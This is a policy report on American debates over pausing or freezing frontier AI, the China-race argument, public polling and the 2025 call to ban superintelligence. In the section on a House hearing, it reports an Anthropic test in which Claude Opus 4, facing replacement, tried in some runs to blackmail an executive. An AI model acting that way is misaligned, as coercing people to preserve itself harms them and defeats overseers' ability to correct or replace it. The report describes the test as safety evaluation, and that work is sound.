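# US coalitions for and against freezing frontier AI, and the argument about China

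## What a freeze would mean, who argues about it, and the case built on China

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few American companies, known as the frontier labs, train most of them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek trail them. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips running in data centers for weeks or months. Since 2023, Americans have argued over whether to halt or slow that work. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but no major lab agreed.

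People who want a freeze mainly fear that AI systems will escape human control or help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. The most common reply is that if the United States stopped, China would carry on and take the lead. Polls suggest that most Americans want AI slowed and also want their country to stay ahead of China, so both sides can cite public support.

### What people mean by a "pause"

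A freeze is a halt to training or deploying AI systems above some threshold, which a law could set by what a system can do or by how much computing power went into it. A pause is a freeze that its supporters intend to be temporary. In everyday use, though, "pause" covers at least six proposals, some of which would stop very little.

Under a unilateral freeze, the United States would stop alone. Ross Douthat, a newspaper columnist, raised this possibility in May 2025 when he interviewed Vice President JD Vance for The New York Times' *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), asking whether the government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. A mutual freeze would bind both the United States and China. In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Nate Soares, who co-wrote a bestseller predicting that superhuman AI would kill everyone,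 says he wants the two countries and others to band together to stop it. Such an agreement needs verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others are keeping their word.

A conditional freeze starts or ends on a stated condition. At *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, a June 25, 2025, hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, said that nobody should release human-level AI, American or Chinese, until we know it is safe. His condition would restrict release but not training. A freeze could also depend on China's conduct, with each country stopping only while the other does.

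Pacing is milder than a freeze because developers slow down, rather than stop, so that safety work and oversight can keep up. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments of this kind. Experts assessed them in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

A superintelligence ban would leave today's models legal but forbid future AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. A public statement in 2025 called for such a ban. The ban would be difficult to draft because somebody must decide which training runs would produce such AI before anyone has seen the results.

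Finally, a data-center moratorium would stop new construction, but existing data centers would go on training models. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont began calling for a moratorium in December 2025. Many people dislike new data centers for reasons unrelated to AI risk. Dan Cassino, who runs the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, said in Roll Call's April 2026 article *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* that voters of both parties partly blame data centers for rising energy prices.

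### Who is arguing

Five groups and the White House do most of the arguing, and every one of them is split.

The AI companies build the models or the chips that run them. At a conference, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called selling advanced chips to China "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*. Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, disagreed at the same event. She accepted controls on the most advanced chips but wanted other countries to build on American technology.

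Investors fund the companies and, increasingly, political campaigns. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute*, one speaker sardonically described Republicans who take money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and accept its co-founder's assurance that AI needs no regulation. But other investors own stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders now propose to slow down.

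National-security hawks' first priority is denying China a military and technological advantage. Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House China committee, said in the South China Morning Post's *China willing to buy or steal US tech to get ahead* that China will buy what American technology it can and steal the rest. Hawks mostly agree about chips but disagree about whether domestic safety rules weaken the United States.

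Safety advocates campaign for limits on advanced AI because of the risk of catastrophe. Soares wants advanced AI stopped. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, is about as much a hawk as a safety advocate. He also warns that people may lose control of superintelligence, but he told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that America must dominate "through deregulation and acceleration".

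Members of Congress disagree within both parties. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, told the Axios conference that beating China must come before regulating AI safety. Krishnamoorthi talks about Beijing just as fiercely but wants a safety law.

The White House wants to win the AI race, but its officials disagree about what winning means. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, measures it by market share, which favours selling to China. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, in a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), spoke of an arms race that the country cannot lose.

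### The China argument

Opponents of a halt seldom set their reasoning out in full. Written down, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Leadership in AI will decide military and economic power.
2. China is close behind the United States.
3. China would not stop if the United States did.
4. So a US halt would transfer the lead to China.

Vance gave the best-known official version of the China argument in his answer to Douthat, and it was more hesitant than its reputation suggests. He first said he did not know whether the government could take a pause. He explained why with a question: if the United States paused and the People's Republic of China did not, would Americans end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI"? The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race* repeated the warning as a possibility but left out the "I don't know". Vance did not reject a pause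 that China joined. He had read the paper by Douthat's previous guest, who had predicted imminent disaster from AI, and he worried aloud about a world without cybersecurity. He thought the Catholic Church was better equipped than the American government to give moral leadership on AI.

His other remarks on AI are mixed. In March 2025 Vance told an audience of innovators that "we shouldn't be afraid of artificial intelligence". By September 2026 he had expressed a darker view, as the title of Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) shows.

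Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank, made the argument more confidently at the June 2025 hearing. He told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that the United States could fail if it acted on its fears and slowed down enough for China to overtake it, or if it let China poach its innovations.

People reject the conclusion for different reasons. Some doubt that AI leadership decides power. Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, told the hearing that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably emerge as the century's superpower and set the rules for everyone else. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin, however, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that even a hugely intelligent system needs data, tools and physical experiments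 to make breakthroughs, and that these take time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution doubts that "race" is the right word because, as he said on The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, the two countries want very different things from AI. Safety advocates such as Soares make the more drastic objection that if nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first gains no power from it and dies along with the rest.

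Others deny that China is close. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent does not support a halt, but in another clip played by Brookings he said that the Chinese "are trailing substantially". His claim weakens the China argument, because a country with a long lead can stop briefly and stay ahead. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, told the House committee that China was multiple years behind the Taiwanese and Dutch companies that make the best chips and the machines for producing them.

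The hawks' own account of how China catches up raises a further difficulty. Mahnken called China a fast follower, whose innovation system depends on what others invent. Moolenaar said that DeepSeek had used distilled American models, which means training a new model on the output of an existing one. If they are right, an American halt would also deprive Chinese labs of new models to copy, and China might draw level without pulling ahead. This is uncertain, since labs that copy well may learn to lead. But the conclusion requires China to keep advancing at the same speed without new American models to follow, and none of the three premises establishes that it would.

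Supporters of a mutual freeze dispute the claim that China would not stop. They can accept that Beijing would never stop alone and still think it might stop under an agreement it could verify. There was little evidence against that view at the hearing. Mahnken offered a "suspicion" that China was not having a similar conversation about the risks. Representative Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, but her time ran out before anyone could answer. That risk would give Beijing a selfish reason to hold back.

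The last kind of opponent accepts all three premises but disputes that the conclusion follows. Beall told the committee that what matters is the two countries' relative speed, so Washington can also protect its lead by slowing China down. On that view, the United States can exercise some caution at home without losing its lead, provided that chip controls are effective. How much caution depends on the size of the lead and how long the controls delay China.

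### One rivalry, opposite policies

Politicians still use the race with China to support a wide range of policies. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party subtitled its hearing "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Nobody there disputed that US AI must lead, but they used the claim to argue for at least four policies.

One was to remove limits. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, thought American innovators would win if government got out of their way. Congress was then debating a moratorium on state AI laws, a form of preemption, which is federal action that blocks states from making or enforcing their own rules. Asked about the moratorium, Beall said that thousands of state bills would slow the country down against China, but that the public wanted guardrails. He preferred federal guardrails that replaced the states'.

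Another was to tighten export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Moolenaar was promoting a bill to make companies verify where their chips end up. Beall cited an estimate that smugglers had moved 100,000 advanced chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in a single year. He also wanted to close a gap that let Chinese firms rent restricted chips through cloud services.

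Clark agreed about chips and also called for testing. He described an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 work as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs Claude tried to blackmail him. Clark stressed that the set-up was extreme and that Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in the real world, but he wanted the federal government to be able to test for it. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether outside checks should be mandatory for high-risk uses. Clark thought it was too early to say.

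Representative Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, raised the worry with the witnesses that safety and speed conflict. Clark replied that airbags and seat belts had made the car market bigger, and that Anthropic had seen no trade-off so far. When asked whether too much emphasis on safety could reduce speed, Mahnken said "Absolutely". Clark's answer may well hold for testing and security, which make a product easier to sell, but it does not support a freeze, because a company that stops training gives up speed by definition.

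The remaining policy was a deal with Beijing. Representative Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted something like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI. Beall proposed a narrow dialogue with China if very powerful and uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, and only with adequate verification. Mahnken thought any such agreement was a long way off. Moran asked what red line China must not cross. Beall placed it at recursive self-improvement, when AI systems begin to build their own successors. He said the danger starts there and government had to be involved in testing at that point. Moran agreed about the line and repeated that America had to win.

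By April 2026, when Roll Call surveyed the talk in Congress, the list had grown. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, invoked the arms race at a meeting on a bill to let the president waive some environmental requirements for mineral refineries. His Kentucky colleague Andy Barr invoked it to support coal. Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, used it to criticize the Trump administration for letting companies sell some less advanced chips to China. Joe Khawam, a former State Department attorney, told Roll Call that the competition was real but that politicians used the story of a race to "unlock" policies that should be judged on their own merits. That seems right, and it applies to a freeze as well. Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, was already tired of hearing that the country must win, and asked what strategies it had for doing so.

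In early December 2026, Republicans still control both chambers of Congress, but Democrats won both in November and take over in January 2027. President Trump remains in office, so a bill to freeze frontier AI would need either his consent or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

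## What Americans tell pollsters about slowing AI and staying ahead of China

A bill to freeze AI would need strong public pressure to get past those obstacles. It might have some, since nearly two-thirds of American adults told pollsters in September 2026 that AI was developing too fast. But many Americans also want to compete with China, very few want AI stopped altogether, and other issues matter more to voters.

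### Two polls from September 2026

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research is a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. It interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone from September 24 to 28, 2026. It drew them from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. The margin of sampling error was plus or minus 2.9 percentage points.

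The center asked whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Labow reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) that 64% said too fast and 8% too slowly. Another 27% chose "about right", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. The margin of error is larger for a single party than for the whole sample, so it is safer to describe Republicans as about evenly split than to say most of them wanted a slower pace.

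Respondents also rated possible government priorities on AI. About 8 in 10 said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed about control, workers and innovation, but Republicans were more likely to give a high rating to competing with China, and Democrats to addressing environmental harm.

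CBS News and the polling company YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults a week earlier, between September 16 and 18, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few people wanted AI stopped completely, and people generally preferred to slow it down. Most said the United States needs to develop AI to be competitive and must do so faster than China. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others.

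In the CBS News poll, opinions did not follow party or age closely, but people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic. AP-NORC, however, found a 22-point gap between the parties on the pace of development. The polls may differ because of their questions, since AP-NORC's respondents also agreed across party lines when asked about human control instead of speed.

Leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown that month, and the news could have made people more receptive to the idea. That cannot be the whole explanation, because similar results date back to 2023. That year, YouGov surveyed 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for more cautious AI development. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that 72% of voters wanted to slow development down and 8% wanted to speed it up. In May 2026, 71% of Americans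 told The Economist and YouGov that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The pollsters used different methods, so the lower figure of 64% in September 2026 does not show that concern has faded.

### How many people hold both views

The AP-NORC results can be used to estimate roughly how many people both think AI is moving too fast and give a high priority to competing with China. The Associated Press described the share who prioritize competing with China only as slightly smaller than "about half", so this estimate uses 47% as an illustration.

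Start with the 36% of the sample who did not say that AI was developing too fast. Suppose every one of them rated competition with China highly. They would account for 36 of the 47 points, and the remaining 11 would have to come from people who did say "too fast". So at least 11% of adults hold both views. In general, if p% of a sample hold one view and q% hold another, the share who hold both is at least

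p + q − 100,

which here is 64 + 47 − 100 = 11. If the sum is below 100, the two groups need not overlap at all. With 45% instead of 47%, the minimum would be 9%, and sampling error could take a few more points off either figure.

The minimum overlap would occur only if everyone who does not think AI is moving too fast gave a high priority to competing with China, which is unlikely. The maximum is 47%, which would mean that everyone who gives competition with China a high priority also thinks AI is moving too fast. If the two opinions were unrelated, 64% of the 47%, or about 30% of adults, would hold both. The real figure is probably a little lower, since Republicans are more likely to give priority to China and less likely to say AI is moving too fast. Even so, tens of millions of people hold both views.

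The same reasoning applies to the CBS News poll, even without exact percentages, because two majorities of the same sample must overlap. Most respondents worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and most wanted the United States to develop it faster than China, so some must have held both views.

These views can be consistent. A person can want both countries to slow down and the United States to stay ahead, or want American companies to be more careful and still expect them to win. Someone who says AI is moving "too fast" may also oppose a law to slow it, because they dislike federal regulation more than the pace of AI.

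### How much Americans want to lead

Whether most Americans want to beat China depends on how strong a preference the pollster asks about. In June, Pew Research Center (2026), which is nonpartisan and takes no policy positions, asked how important it was "for the U.S. to be the world's leader in developing" AI. 22% answered "extremely important", 21% "very important" and 34% "somewhat important", while another 22% thought it not too important or not at all important. In total, 77% considered leadership at least somewhat important, but fewer than half (43%) considered it very or extremely important.

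RAND, a policy research organization that does much of its work for the federal government, surveyed its American Life Panel in the spring of 2025. According to Roll Call, 37% of respondents rated US leadership in AI as "critical". That roughly fits Pew's figures, since "critical" is a stronger word than "important".

TechNet, a lobbying group for technology companies, got a much larger number by asking voters whether they would be concerned if adversaries like China were winning the race on AI. In its *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 69% said they would be. The poll surveyed 1,978 registered voters between November 22 and 24, 2025, and had a margin of error of 2 points. The question didn't ask respondents to weigh a trade-off, and a person could be concerned about a Chinese lead and still want American labs to slow down. TechNet presented the result alongside its finding that 75% of voters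 wanted a single national AI policy. TechNet's members would benefit from such a policy if it spared them from complying with different laws in each state.

Many Americans doubt that their country leads in AI. In Pew's survey of 3,488 adults, 36% thought China was more advanced, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought the two were about equal and 33% were not sure. Bessent, by contrast, claims that the Chinese are trailing substantially. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reported that only 15% of Americans were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in a decade. That figure comes from Gallup's work with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen American competitiveness.

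Semafor compared this with 1965, when nearly half of Americans believed their country was ahead of Russia in space. The comparison is not quite fair, because the older question was about who was ahead at the time, while the newer one was about how confident people were looking ten years ahead. Pew's 12% is more comparable to the 1965 figure, and it is even lower.

The usual argument about China is that a US halt would give China the lead. People who think China already leads cannot accept that version, but they could still fear falling further behind, or they could conclude that racing has not worked very well so far. Pew's figures do not show which reaction is more common.

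### When pollsters make people choose

Because so many people want both caution and leadership, questions that make them choose are more informative. Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose in a poll that a Democratic and a Republican firm conducted together from December 12 to 15, 2025 (margin of error 3 points). About 8 in 10 preferred careful development to manage potential risks to the United States, while about 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities in every group that Fox News described chose caution, although men, Republicans and voters aged 65 and over were more likely to choose rapid development.

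The Fox News result is more persuasive because the network has a conservative audience and no obvious interest in finding support for caution. The result also suggests that concern about China seldom leads people to want faster AI development. In TechNet's poll, taken three weeks earlier, 69% said they would be concerned if China took the lead, but only about 20% of Fox News's respondents chose to go fast to prevent that.

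The AI Policy Institute had found a similar result in a June 2024 survey of 1,040 Americans, with a margin of error of 3.4 points. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The institute campaigns for caution, and its wording made the careful approach more appealing by describing it as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. A national-security hawk could choose this option without wanting any slowdown in training.

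Another of the institute's questions mentioned China directly. In response, 23% wanted the United States to build powerful AI as fast as possible, outpace China and gain a decisive advantage, while 50% wanted it to use its lead to keep powerful AI out of every country's hands, through safety limits and strict testing. But the second option assumes that the United States is ahead and can make other countries obey, so respondents could reject the race without considering that the United States might lose it.

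The Fox News question has a milder version of this problem. "Careful" is an attractive word, and respondents could choose it without believing that care would let China overtake the United States. To test the China argument properly, a pollster would have to ask whether people would still slow American AI if China then took the lead. Many of the 8 in 10 might say yes, but their answer to the Fox News question does not show that they would.

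America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling effort linked to Newt Gingrich, the former Republican Speaker of the House, came closer. It asked people whether they preferred policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and then asked again. The second time, 33% preferred those policies. The project calls this a 14% increase, which presumably means a rise of 14 percentage points from 19%.

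Fourteen points is a large shift after one reminder, and it suggests that the China argument persuades some people. But the design probably exaggerates the effect. Everyone heard the warning, so there was no comparison group, and respondents who answer the same question before and after a warning can easily guess what the pollster expects. A randomized experiment would avoid this by giving the warning to a random half of the sample and comparing the two halves. Respondents also heard no reply to the warning, whereas voters in a real campaign would hear about the risks of AI too. Even under conditions that favoured the China argument, two-thirds of respondents did not choose the fastest development.

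The project also found that 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Supporters of a mutual freeze would answer that verification is meant for countries that don't trust each other. The project's question was about trust, so the result doesn't show how people would feel about an agreement with inspections.

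Democratic and Republican voters disagree more about cooperating with other countries on AI than about being cautious with it. Fox News (2026) asked voters between May 15 and 18 whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on regulating AI, and 51% favored coordinating while 49% favored acting independently. Six in 10 Democrats wanted to coordinate and 6 in 10 Republicans wanted to act alone. This partisan split makes it harder to build a coalition around a mutual freeze. Such a freeze answers the objection that China would carry on, but it requires an international agreement, which many Republican voters distrust.

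Sponsors often use polls to support a campaign. The AI Policy Institute could cite polls showing that the public wants caution, and TechNet could cite polls showing that the public fears falling behind and wants a single national policy. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) appeared alongside a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Sponsorship doesn't make the answers false, but a sponsor decides which questions to ask and which results to emphasize, so agreement between AP-NORC, CBS News and Fox News is stronger evidence than advocates' polls.

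### Why the support has so little effect

In 2023, Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that the AI Policy Institute's first results appeared to show "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion", according to Vox. Three years later, the public is still cautious, and the United States has no law that would halt or slow frontier AI.

Part of the reason is that the issue carries little weight when people decide how to vote. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about 4 in 10 voters in the November 2026 midterms named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, leaving roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues combined. CBS News' own exit poll (2026) found the same top two issues, though immigration came second among people who voted Republican.

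AI appears more important to voters when a pollster asks about it alone. Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports a survey, published by a policy group called the Rainey Center, in which 81% of voters said it was essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. This is consistent with the exit polls, because people can call an issue important without ranking it above others. They have only one vote per office, and most of them base it on other issues.

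AI had its greatest effect on the 2026 vote through data centers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that they were a major factor for more than half of voters, compared with roughly 9 in 10 for government corruption and a similar share for the cost of living. Large majorities opposed a data center in their own community, and most of those opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed a new data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. A Republican legislator who supports data centers can conclude that the disagreement will lose them few votes.

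Opposition to data centers is also an imperfect measure of support for a freeze. CBS News found that views on data centers were connected to views on AI in general, and that most voters thought AI would do more harm than good. But its polling earlier in the year traced scepticism about local data centers to their effects on the environment and resources. People worried about their water or their electricity bills might be satisfied if the company built somewhere else.

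Those bills may also limit the appeal of the China argument. Dan Cassino, the Fairleigh Dickinson pollster, told Roll Call that talk of a race could energize Republicans and make data centers easier to accept. He doubted this would be enough, because Americans had already heard during the war with Iran that higher energy prices were worth paying for national security, and "voters by and large aren't buying that".

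### Nobody they trust to do it

Public caution about AI might still shape policy if one party saw an advantage in taking up the cause, but neither party is widely trusted on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side was better. In an earlier NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted in late February and early March, 33% said neither party would be good at handling AI, 20% favoured Republicans and 19% favoured Democrats. President Trump, who opposes slowing down because he thinks China would benefit, also rates poorly, with 31% of adults approving of his handling of AI and 67% disapproving.

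Because the issue is unclaimed, a party that took a firm position might win some of the 39%. In the September CBS News poll, more people wanted the government to restrict AI development than to promote it. But the party would have to convince voters who are unhappy with politicians in general. In the November CBS News exit poll, neither party had a favourable rating from a majority of voters.

Americans also disagree about who should oversee AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About 1 in 10 wanted no regulation. Support for industry oversight is surprising, because 82% of voters told the AI Policy Institute in 2023 that they did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. Some of Fox News's respondents may have chosen the companies because they trusted politicians even less.

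The split matters for a freeze because only the federal government could impose one nationally or agree to a mutual one, and only about a third of the voters in the Fox News poll chose Congress or the president. State governments cannot make a treaty with China, and companies' promises would last only as long as the companies chose to keep them.

### What "slow" is supposed to mean

Support also depends on what people think a slowdown would involve. In the 2025 Axios Harris 100 Poll, 77% of respondents wanted companies to get AI right, even if progress was slower, rather than move quickly and risk mistakes, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). That is close to the 8 in 10 who chose careful development for Fox News, but the Harris question was not about China or government limits, and a company could satisfy those respondents by testing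 its chatbot longer before selling it.

The wording of a question can even change which age group appears most cautious. In the Axios Harris poll, 91% of baby boomers preferred the measured approach, against 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials. But in the Fox News and AP-NORC polls, people under 30 were more likely than older people to favour a slower pace or to say AI was moving too fast. One plausible reason is that older people dislike faulty products and younger people fear for their jobs, though none of these pollsters tested that. These results don't show whether a campaign to slow AI would appeal more to older or younger people.

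The six proposals called a pause would do very different things, and the polls most clearly support the mildest, which is pacing. It fits what CBS News found and leaves room for the United States to stay ahead. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute and advocates caution, said much the same to TIME about his own poll results in 2024. He conceded that voters did not see stopping AI as an option, but said they also thought it risky to give the industry free rein and wanted a "third way" with guardrails.

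Many people who want AI slowed are also worried about something other than frontier training. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, was most afraid of losing his job to self-driving trucks. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026, 70% of respondents thought AI would probably reduce job opportunities, up 14 points in a year. A freeze on training more capable models might slow later job losses, but companies could still use existing models to replace workers, so voters who supported the freeze to protect jobs could still see them disappear.

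The Associated Press also spoke to Stephanie Stewart, a Utah schoolteacher who uses AI for her own work and is frustrated by Trump's opposition to regulating it. She rejected the argument that "they're doing it, so we have to do it". But she wanted protections for children, teenagers and people's privacy, all of which Congress could provide without slowing the training of frontier models.

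## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence and the safety advocates behind it

Very few Americans want to stop AI altogether, so a general freeze is hard to campaign for. In October 2025, safety advocates instead called for a ban on superintelligence, which nobody had built yet.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on October 22, 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The signers would lift the ban only once most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and only with "strong public buy-in". The institute also published a poll that day in which 64% of Americans agreed that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on safety.

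A short preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's own account of the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), used a looser definition that requires the AI to beat all humans at only "most" cognitive tasks. A system that was better than anyone at mathematics, law and programming, but very bad at running a company, might meet the second definition but not the first. The signers also did not say who would decide whether scientists agreed, or how much public support would be enough.

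More than 800 people had signed by the first day, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). By the end of the month there were almost 65,000 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The statement's page showed 71,390 in July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. If that figure is right, the list hardly grew after the first ten days. But the institute's list of open letters gives 134,015, perhaps because it counts partner petitions differently.

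The range of signers drew more attention than their number. They included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's highest award for work that led to modern AI, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also signed, as did Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Bush and Obama. Signers on the right included the broadcaster Glenn Beck and Steve Bannon, chief strategist in President Trump's first term.

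### From a six-month pause to a ban with no end date

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) had instead asked for a six-month pause in frontier training. The signers wanted a public, verifiable pause that included "all key actors". If the labs did not act quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would enforce. The letter collected 31,810 signatures.

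No major company paused. Elon Musk, the best-known signer, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune (2023). Two months later he signed a 22-word statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it did not commit him to any specific action.

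The 2025 request is milder than the 2023 one in the short run, because it would let companies keep training better models until they approach superintelligence, while the 2023 pause would have stopped the next generation of models. But the ban could last for decades, whereas the pause could have ended after six months. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed both, said the 2025 request was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That reading is generous, since the text includes the word "prohibition".

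The change came partly because the pause letter had become a liability, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, published in his newsletter, thezvi. He had declined to sign the letter in 2023 but was glad at first that it existed. He later decided he had been wrong to be glad, because opponents spent years using the letter to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI, including people who had never wanted a pause.

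The institute had also stopped expecting companies to act voluntarily. Max Tegmark, its president, told Castanet that he had written to the heads of all the major American developers but didn't expect them to sign, because they felt an "irresistible pressure" not to let a rival overtake them. He wanted to stigmatize the race to superintelligence until "the U.S. government just steps in".

### What would the law say?

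The most persistent critic was Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and now works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He said that any real policy behind the statement "would not feel nice to sign". He thought that without global coordination somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, but that a global body strong enough to prevent this would itself be dangerous. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, agreed with him and dismissed the statement as a "Stop AI" letter.

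In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, the podcaster Liron Shapira hosted a debate between the two men about the call to prohibit superintelligence. Ball's main objection was that a law would have to define superintelligence, and that any workable definition would cover useful systems, which would then be banned. He imagined an AI that had solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, reasoned about law better than any person and sped up AI research. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would be especially dangerous.

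Tegmark replied that no definition was necessary. He wanted to treat AI like medicines, requiring companies to show independent experts that a system's benefits outweighed its harms before selling it. His example was thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. He wrongly claimed that it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve the drug, and most of the victims were born abroad. The actual history supports his argument better, because the regulator prevented harm by demanding evidence in advance.

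This answers the objection about definitions but turns the proposal into a licensing system, as Ball noticed at once. Tegmark agreed that he was copying the rules for other technologies. A licensing agency would still have to decide which systems were powerful enough to need its approval, so part of the definition problem remains. Medicine regulators approve finished products, but an AI agency that did the same would act too late if the danger begins when a company trains a system or uses it internally.

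Ball also objected that researchers cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, so a ban would have to exempt somebody, and the exempt group would hold a monopoly. He expected workers and businesses threatened by AI to use the new agency against the technology, and a rule about extinction could then turn into a rule that no model may cause job losses. After Tegmark asked him whom the company would pay if everyone was dead, Ball did accept that lawsuits are a poor remedy for the worst disasters.

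Other signers defended the lack of detail. Tegmark said people were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball thought child labour was much easier to regulate than superintelligence. Mowshowitz said the statement was meant to show people how many others opposed building superintelligence, and that plans could come later. He also said critics who thought superintelligence was many years away had little reason to object, since a sensible ban would not affect them until then.

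The condition about public support has received less scrutiny. One of his readers asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met it, and suspected it was an excuse to stop AI more or less forever. People have accepted new technologies without a vote. But if nobody can say what would satisfy the condition, a prohibition its supporters call conditional could become permanent.

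### Three answers to the China argument

Neither the 2023 letter nor the 2025 statement mentions China. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reported that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House said the institute's efforts would slow innovation and cede ground to China. Safety groups answer this argument in three ways, and some use more than one.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of superhuman AI for more than two decades, wants governments to jointly halt the development of superintelligence under a verified treaty. Its president, Nate Soares, signed the statement, although he would have worded it differently. Its researchers have drafted an international agreement that could postpone superintelligence for decades. PauseAI, which organizes volunteers and protests, and ControlAI, which lobbies legislators,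 also campaign for an international agreement.

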